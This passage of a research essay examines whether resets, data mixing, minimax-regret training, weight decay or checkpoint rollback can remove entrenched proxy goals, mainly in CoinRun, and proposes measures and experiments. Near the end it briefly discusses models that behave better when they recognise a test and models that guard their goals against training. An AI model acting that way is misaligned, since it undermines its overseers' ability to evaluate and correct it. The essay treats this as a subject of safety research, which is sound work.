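CPR was the only method that never collapsed in 15 runs. The researchers defined a collapse as a drop of at least 8,000 below an earlier peak for at least 4 million steps. CPR also had the best final score on a sequence of three simple video games, 52 compared with 15 for the next best method, but there were only five runs and the results varied widely. On a simulated humanoid, it added about 6% to training time.

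That is a small drawback for a method that keeps a network able to learn, but the method is probably a poor way to remove a goal. Suppose a small reset made a CoinRun agent worse at reaching the wall. Its reward would fall, and training would send larger gradients to the units the agent needed for going right. Those units would then score higher, and later resets would change them less. CPR might therefore protect a proxy goal as long as that goal earned reward.

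### Counting the compute

Suppose engineers reset a network k times during a long run, and each recovery takes a fraction r of the compute of the original run. Then

extra compute = k × r

as a share of the original run. The figures below are illustrative and assume four resets.

| Compute for each recovery | Extra compute in total | Share of a fixed budget left for the original training |
|---|---|---|
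| 5% | 20% | 83% |
| 25% | 100% | 50% |

If recovering from each of four partial resets costs 25% of the original run, the resets double the total cost. For the same money, developers could finish the original run and then train a second network from scratch on all the data mixed together, so that no data would have the advantage of coming first. The resets are worth the money only if each recovery costs much less than 25%.

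The amount of training needed for recovery varies greatly. Nikishin and colleagues' agents often recovered within a few thousand steps, while the language models that Lee and colleagues damaged most heavily needed a substantial share of their pretraining data.

Early resets should take less compute to recover from, because the network has less to relearn. If each recovery takes a fixed fraction r of the training done so far, resets at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the run add 2r of the full run's training in total, instead of the 4r they would add if each recovery took a fraction r of the full run. But early resets are the most likely to happen before evidence against a proxy goal appears in training.

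AltNet avoids the drop in performance after a reset, but it trains two networks at once, which roughly doubles the number of updates if each stays the same size. In one test, it did about as well with two smaller networks that together had as many weights as the usual single network. Nobody has shown that large language models could shrink this way without losing ability.

### Early values worth keeping

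A reset can erase good early values as easily as bad goals, so it could undo deliberate training like that of Minder and colleagues, who taught values throughout pretraining. The more a model's good behaviour depends on such early training, the more of it a deep reset could destroy.

Persistent early goals can also protect a model from bad later training. Suppose a faulty reward function occasionally rewards a model for deceiving users. A model whose honesty is hard to change might stay mostly honest, while one that engineers keep resetting could more easily learn to deceive. Resets give later training more influence, which helps only if the later data reflects what the designers want better than the earlier data did.

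Supporters of resets can reply that developers could retrain the good values after each reset. Developers would have to keep the original safety data, include enough of it in every recovery phase, and test the system before letting it act again. Some evidence suggests that lost safety training can return quickly. In Minder and colleagues' models, fine-tuning on chemistry weakened refusals, and a small amount of the old safety data restored them. But no one had reset those models' weights, so their pretraining was still there to build on.

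Some values may be harder to restore than others. If a value generalises well because the model was trained on it alongside every kind of text, brief retraining may restore the right answers to familiar questions but not the same behaviour elsewhere. Other good tendencies may come from ordinary text that nobody has labelled as safety data. Developers might have no test for them and never notice if a reset removed them.

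The reply also weakens the case for resetting at all, because developers with data that good could first try adding it to ordinary training.

### Mixing later data into early training

Harwani and Zheng propose Exposure Therapy, a method meant to prevent early data from dominating. At each step, the algorithm has a fixed probability of replacing the scheduled batch with examples from data the model would otherwise see later. The total number of steps stays the same. For their language models, they set the probability at 30% and drew the examples from a fixed tenth of the English data.

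In the 1-billion-weight models that had not started with English, Exposure Therapy reduced the final error on English in every case. It also reduced the combined error on English and the earlier data.

The benefit may have come from the amount of English rather than its timing. English made up 37.5% of all updates without Exposure Therapy and about 56% with it (30% of the first half and 82.5% of the second). The models given Exposure Therapy therefore trained on 50% more English, and the more even mixture might also explain their lower combined error. A fairer comparison would add the same amount of English near the end.

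In another test, models with 100 million weights trained on English first and then only on the new data. Early exposure to the new data made little difference when that data was code or mathematics, but helped when it was German or Finnish.

In CoinRun, the equivalent would be to train from the start on some levels with a moved coin, so that going right never earned full reward for long. Engineers wouldn't need to know what the proxy goal was, but they would need the later data in advance. The language-model experiments measured error, so any effect on goals is again an inference.

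### Training where the agent falls furthest short

The regret-based methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested pursue an objective called minimax regret, where regret is again the agent's shortfall from the best possible score. The aim is to find

the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner, but the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels. On those levels it scores 0.1 when 0.9 is possible, a regret of 0.8, and on the rest it scores perfectly. Its regret averages only 0.008 across all levels, so ordinary training may leave this behaviour in place. Minimax-regret training would concentrate on the levels where the mouse fails, because it minimises the largest regret.

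Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the levels. The guarantee holds for any proxy goal. They assume that the algorithm can always find the levels with the highest regret, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the algorithm falls short.

In practice, algorithms have to estimate regret. When the researchers supplied the true best score for each level, their most flexible method avoided goal misgeneralisation in all three grid worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. Without that information, the method instead used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. If the mouse has never reached the cheese on a level, its best and latest scores there are both zero, so its estimated regret is also zero. The method may then pass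 over a level that could correct the mouse's goal.

Of the alternatives to resets, this one has the most direct evidence, because the experiments tested which goal the agents pursued. The method requires a way to generate or revisit many situations and a correct reward in the unusual ones. A maze simulator can provide both. But much of a language model's training involves open-ended requests for which nobody knows the best possible score, so it is unclear how well the method would work there.

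### Shrinking the weights throughout training

Developers can choose how strongly weight decay shrinks a network's weights. At each update,

fraction removed = learning rate × λ

where λ is the strength of the decay. The effect resembles a continuous shrink and perturb without the random noise. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tested whether stronger decay in pretraining makes a model better at learning later.

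The common default for λ, the strength of weight decay, is 0.1. With the training settings used for one model with 1 billion weights, decay by itself would leave roughly 80% of a weight's starting value at the end of pretraining if λ were 0.1, and about 12% if it were 1.0. Stronger decay therefore makes early changes fade more unless training keeps renewing them.

The researchers pretrained models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including one on refusing harmful requests. On the reasoning tasks, a λ of 1.0 worked best for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the best value was 0.3. That setting slightly raised the model's error after pretraining, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved its performance after fine-tuning.

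Stronger decay needs no recovery period, and developers already use decay in most pretraining. However, in the model that trained for longest, raising λ to 1.0 reduced accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests from 61% to 56% before fine-tuning. Models that learned new tasks better also sometimes lost more of what they already knew, which could include good early values.

None of these experiments tested goals. If a proxy goal kept earning reward, training would keep reinforcing the weights it depends on, so weight decay alone may do little against it. *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the benefit extends to much larger models or to models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

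### Going back to a checkpoint

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If bad behaviour appears, they can return to a checkpoint from before it began. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines this remedy for the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code.

On average, the models had done 93% of their learning on the coding task before the broader misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, stopping training earlier avoided the misalignment completely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, the last safe checkpoints kept 75% and 87% of the performance.

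Rollback loses little useful learning here because the unwanted behaviour appeared after most of it. But proxy goals may often develop before most useful skills. A CoinRun agent probably starts moving right before it becomes good at dodging enemies, so rolling back to a checkpoint without the proxy goal would also remove most of the agent's skill and amount to starting training again.

Developers also need a test that reveals the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues studied models that passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the models' bad training data, so a checkpoint that passes such tests may still misbehave.

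### When a reset would still be the better choice

The possible remedies depend on when evidence against the proxy goal appears and what developers know about it. The entries below are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | If that evidence appears only late | If nobody knows what the proxy goal is | If the old data is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial reset | Can use it after the reset | Can still work | Recovery may fail |
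| Exposure Therapy | Comes too late | Can still work | Not affected |
| Minimax regret | Works early only if the algorithm can create such situations | Can still work | Works if a simulator can replace it |
| Stronger weight decay | May make later learning easier | Can still work | Not affected |
| Rollback | Works only if the goal also appeared late | Needs a test that reveals the behaviour | Not affected if the checkpoint survives |

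Resets look best when evidence against a proxy goal arrives late, nobody has identified that goal, and the system can replay its old experience. For example, a warehouse robot might train for months in buildings where the parcels it should collect are always on blue shelves. It then moves to a building where shelf colour doesn't indicate which parcels to collect, but it keeps going to blue shelves. Nobody suspected this habit, so nobody created training examples to correct it or saved a competent version of the robot without it.

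A reset network could relearn to drive and lift from the old records, and learn from the new ones that colour doesn't matter. Engineers would have to sample the new records often enough to outweigh months of success with blue shelves, and keep the robot away from people until it had recovered. They should first try training the existing network on the same mixture, perhaps with a higher learning rate, since that might correct the habit without a reset.

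If engineers know when the new evidence arrived, one reset after collecting enough of it may be sufficient. Periodic resets are useful mainly when they don't know. If each reset takes 5% of the original compute, four resets would use 20% to make it more likely that at least one came at a useful time.

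## How would entrenchment be measured, and what experiment would decide the question?

To test whether resets prevent entrenchment, researchers first need a way to measure how firmly a goal is fixed in a network. Most existing measures are of the network's general ability to learn.

### Why plasticity measures are not enough

Studies of plasticity usually report the share of dormant units, the size of the weights, the speed of learning a new task, or a layer's effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in its activity. None of these depends on which goal the network pursues. A CoinRun agent could quickly learn to dodge a new kind of enemy and still run past the coin, while an agent that learns most things slowly could stop heading to the right if that took only a small change to its last layer.

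Brown and Young's agents come close to the first case. When the goal object changed, their reward often dropped and then recovered rapidly, so they could still learn. Yet they kept much of their preference for the first object's colour and shape, which a test of learning speed would not have detected.

Measurements inside the network don't even track plasticity reliably. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' 106-million-parameter language model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles, after the model had begun to lose plasticity. In their 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew during the first seven cycles while learning improved.

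A network can also regain its ability to learn without generalising well. Juliani and Ash found that layer normalisation cured plasticity loss on the training levels of their jewel mazes. But when they rearranged the pixels between rounds, agents with layer normalisation did worse on new levels than agents with no remedy. Learning a proxy goal is a failure of generalisation, so a cure for plasticity loss could easily leave the proxy goal in place.

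### Counting what the agent goes for

A more direct measure is the agent's behaviour where the two goals conflict:

pursuit rate = episodes in which the agent pursues the intended goal / all disambiguating test episodes

Counting collected coins is not enough, because an agent can hit a coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.1% of them, but a policy that chose randomly among three ways of moving right managed 55.5%. One way to correct for such accidents is

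corrected rate = (observed rate − baseline) / (100% − baseline)

which gives the standard agent only 8%. Even that is probably too high, because the trained agent is better at surviving obstacles and so passes more coins.

For a fairer baseline that uses the agent's own skill, researchers could hide the coin from the agent and count how often it still passes through the coin's position. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline with an invisible coin.

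The test levels should also force the agent to choose between the coin and the end wall, for example by putting the coin on a side path away from the wall. Researchers would record whether the agent reached the coin first, the wall first or neither. If it often reached neither, that would suggest a lack of ability and provide little evidence about its goal.

Langosco and colleagues also tried a formal way to tell the two failures apart. In a small grid world, they calculated whether each path better fitted an agent with a goal or a device with fixed reactions. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed for a policy that headed for the goal's old position, compared with 7% for a policy that had lost its way. But it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

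How often an agent pursues a goal can vary a lot with the test situation, and a single overall rate can hide this. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers looked at whether the agent went toward the cheese or the corner when the two routes separated. Three distances, including the one from that point to the cheese, predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent's rate of pursuing the cheese therefore depended partly on where the researchers put it.

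Abdel Sadek and colleagues dealt with this by placing the cheese at 122 positions in the same maze and mapping the agent's score at each one. A CoinRun test should vary the coin's position just as widely.

### Same later training, different start

The primacy sensitivity that Harwani and Zheng measured for prediction error could be adapted to goals. One group of agents, trained proxy-first, would begin with the coin always at the wall. Another, trained target-first, would begin with the coin in random places. Both would then train on the same later levels until their behaviour settled. The measure would be

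goal gap = pursuit rate of target-first agents − pursuit rate of proxy-first agents

If the rates were 90% and 60%, the gap of 30 percentage points could come from the amount of disambiguating data rather than its timing, because the target-first agents would have seen far more displaced coins in total.

Two more groups would help separate these explanations. The first would start from new random weights and train only on the later levels, to test whether the early training made the difference. The second would train on all the proxy-first group's levels in random order, to measure how much the order matters when the levels are the same. Even on the same levels, the groups' experience could never match exactly, because it depends on how the agents behave.

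### The cost of switching goals

The goal gap shows whether a proxy goal survives a particular course of training. It would also be useful to know how much training it takes to remove the goal. The following measure is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

Researchers save one checkpoint early in training and another late. They train a copy of each on disambiguating data alone and count the steps until the pursuit rate reaches 90%. They do the same with an unrelated task, such as dodging a new kind of enemy, because the late network may have become slower at learning in general.

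| What the copy has to learn | Steps from the early checkpoint | Steps from the late checkpoint | Late / early |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pursue the intended goal | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 |
| To dodge a new enemy | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |

The goal-specific factor is 4 / 1.5, so changing the goal has become about 2.7 times as hard as the general slowdown alone would make it. A factor of 1 would mean that the slowdown accounts for all the added difficulty. The researchers would discard the copies afterwards, as in the Vietnamese test of Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues.

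The early checkpoint should be one where the agent already finishes most ordinary levels and pursues the proxy goal. An agent that can barely jump would need many steps to reach any coin, which would make the late agent look flexible by comparison.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that training in a grid world moved in sudden stages from simple policies with high regret to more complex ones with low regret. At each transition, a geometric measure of complexity rose as regret fell. Researchers could use these transitions to choose checkpoints from different stages, though the measure does not identify the policy's goal.

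The factor is also sensitive to noise because it combines four measurements. If each step count in the table is off by up to 20%, the factor could be anywhere from 1.2 to 6. Some late agents may never reach 90%, and leaving them out would hide the worst cases of entrenchment. Researchers should report the step counts for these agents as "more than" the number of steps allowed.

### Supporting evidence and its faults

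Repeating the training with different random seeds would show whether the same early data always leads to the same final goal. If some runs produced agents that seek the coin and others produced agents that go right, training would have more than one stable outcome, and a reset might move a network between them. If every run produced agents that go right, that goal could be either entrenched or just easy to learn.

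Comparing runs with and without resets also takes many seeds. Suppose a proxy goal survives in 80% of runs without a reset and 40% of runs with one. With five runs of each, the goal would survive in at least as many reset runs as non-reset runs about one time in seven. With 20 of each, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Juliani and Ash used five seeds per condition, and Brown and Young used one per training sequence.

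Looking inside the network might reveal a goal that a behavioural test misses. Researchers can train a small model, called a probe, to read information such as the coin's position from the network's internal activity. But a successful probe shows only that the information is there, and the network may not use it to choose actions.

Mini and colleagues went further by changing the activity itself. About halfway through their maze-solving network, they found 11 of 128 channels that tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely action changed in 40% of cases. Activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. But moving the actual cheese steered the agent more effectively than editing the channels, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in other ways,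 and erasing the 11 known channels might have left the goal partly intact.

CoinRun agents may not represent the coin at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a helper to decide when an expert should take over from an agent that had learned to go right. A helper given the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. A helper given only the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without one (13.4%). This second helper tended to call near ledges, where coins often lay.

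This suggests the layer carried little usable information about the coin, though earlier layers might have carried more. The mouse and the CoinRun agent may differ because the cheese's position varied within a small region during training, while the coin was always at the wall.

A feature that serves a proxy goal can also outlast the behaviour it supported. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes small two-layer networks that kept a misleading feature after learning the real one, with a separate group of units for each. A probe could therefore still find the wall feature in an agent that reliably seeks the coin.

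Researchers could test whether such remains matter by trying to bring the old goal back. They would reward the corrected agent for reaching the wall even when the coin was elsewhere, and count the training steps until it went right again. Ordinary levels wouldn't work, because an agent that seeks the coin already earns full reward on them. Researchers should compare the corrected agent with an equally skilled one that has always sought the coin, since going right is easy to learn even without remains of the old goal.

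### An experiment in CoinRun

The main experiment could run as follows:

1. Train 20 networks with different seeds for 100 million steps, with the coin always at the wall.
2. Make ten copies of each network, one for every combination of five reset types and two kinds of later data.
3. Apply the resets, and clear the optimiser's state in every copy so that this can't explain a difference.
4. Train every copy with the compute of another 100 million ordinary steps. For half the copies, the coin stays at the wall. For the others, it is elsewhere in a small share of levels.
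5. Measure the pursuit rate and the performance on ordinary levels at regular intervals.

| Reset | What happens at step 3 |
|---|---|
| None | The network keeps all its weights |
| Last layers | The final layers of both the policy and the critic get new random weights |
| Shrink and perturb | Every weight becomes half its old value plus half a fresh random one |
| Distillation | A new network imitates the old one on ordinary levels, then learns from reward |
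| Full restart | A new network learns from reward alone |

Juliani and Ash used the half-and-half mixture for periodic shrink and perturb in CoinRun. The compute used for imitation during distillation would count towards the total.

The share of coins displaced later in training matters most. If it is too large, ordinary training will correct every agent, and if it is too small, even a fresh network will learn to go right. A pilot should therefore find the smallest share that reliably teaches a fresh network to seek the coin. If networks with the early history also learn to seek it at that share, the goal is not entrenched in this setting. The coin must stay exactly in place during the first half of training, because Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to seek them anywhere.

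Agents trained with equal compute may still differ in skill. A fully restarted network has had only half as much useful training as the others, so it might miss coins because it plays badly. Researchers should therefore also compare the agents when they reach the same performance on ordinary levels.

Three extra groups would make the results easier to interpret. Target-first agents and agents trained on the same levels in random order would allow the comparisons described earlier. A third group would keep all its weights but act more randomly for the first few million steps after the coin starts to move, to test whether a reset helps only by making the agent explore.

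Langosco and colleagues took about 30 hours to run 200 million training steps on one V100 graphics processor. At that speed, the first half of the main experiment would take 300 processor-hours and the 200 copies another 3,000. The extra groups would add about 1,500, bringing the total before testing to about 4,800 processor-hours, which a university laboratory could afford.

Researchers could first run a smaller version in Brown and Young's mazes, which need far less training. They could train an agent to seek blue diamonds, then train it to seek red crosses with blue diamonds as decoys, so that pursuing the old goal would waste time. They could then add resets. Brown and Young's scoring method would suit this version. It gave each object a single score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and the scores predicted the preferred object in 90% of comparisons held out from the fitting.

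### What each result would mean

These predictions are for the copies that train with some displaced coins.

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Every group learns to seek the coin, even without a reset | The proxy goal was not entrenched |
| Every group keeps going right, even after a full restart | There is too little contrary evidence, or the proxy is too easy to learn |
| A full restart works, but continued training and a last-layer reset do not | Later learning builds on early features deep in the network |
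| A last-layer reset works as well as a full restart, but continued training does not | The early layers are adequate, and the final layers hold the preference |
| Acting more randomly works as well as a reset | The agent was avoiding the evidence |

The effect of a last-layer reset is the hardest to predict. Replacing the last layer worked well for Kirichenko and colleagues' waterbird classifiers, which had learned to recognise the birds. Trinh and colleagues' results suggest that a CoinRun agent trained with a fixed coin may not have learned to recognise coins. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that shortcut learning in image networks is spread across layers. Earlier parts of the network mostly helped to encode the misleading feature, while later parts were mostly responsible for losing the useful one. A last-layer reset in CoinRun will therefore probably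 work less well than a deeper one, unless the earlier layers have first learned to detect coins from training with displaced coins.

Testing shrink-and-perturb and distillation would show whether either can provide the benefit of a full restart with less loss of skill. If distillation failed where a full restart succeeded, the new network probably learned the proxy goal from its teacher.

The copies that never see a displaced coin serve as a check, because no reset should teach them to seek it. If their pursuit rate rose anyway, the researchers should first suspect a flaw in the measure. For example, a reset agent might wander more and hit more coins by accident.

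This design resets each network once, when the coin starts to move, but real developers may not know when useful evidence arrives. A follow-up should therefore repeat the best partial reset on a fixed schedule, set without regard to when the coin starts to move. It should compare these periodic resets with a single well-timed reset and with no reset, using the same total compute for all three. Only this follow-up would test whether periodic resets are worthwhile.

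### What a language-model version would need

A language-model experiment would need a proxy goal that the researchers had planted and could recognise. Suppose a model is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that always favours booking the cheapest suitable flight. In the early tasks, the same airline always has the cheapest flight. Later, another airline is sometimes cheaper. A model that keeps choosing the first airline in those cases is pursuing the proxy goal.

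Researchers would also have to check that the model could find the cheapest flight. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may come from limited ability and proposes combining behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal activity before and after it reasons. Researchers could also ask the model which flight is cheapest. If it answers correctly and still books a more expensive one, lack of ability is a poor explanation.

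The natural choice is for each reset to return the weights to their values just before the flight training, which would keep the knowledge from pretraining. Activation stitching could give a rough estimate beforehand of how many layers need to be reset. To save compute, researchers could start every run from the same pretrained model and repeat only the reinforcement learning with many seeds. That would test goals learned in post-training but not those learned in pretraining.

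The tests should include prompts that closely resemble the early tasks, because a correction can hold on standard questions but fail in familiar contexts. The tests should also look like normal work, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, so a high pursuit rate could be misleading. A reset that damages the model's general ability might also make it worse at recognising tests, which could change its behaviour even if its goal stayed the same.

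The flight example can't show whether resets work on a model that guards its goal, because a model has no reason to hide a habit of choosing one airline. To test that, researchers would need a model that understands its training and has a goal it tries to preserve. They could compare its behavior when it believes its answers will affect its training with its behavior when it believes they won't, then repeat the comparison after a reset.
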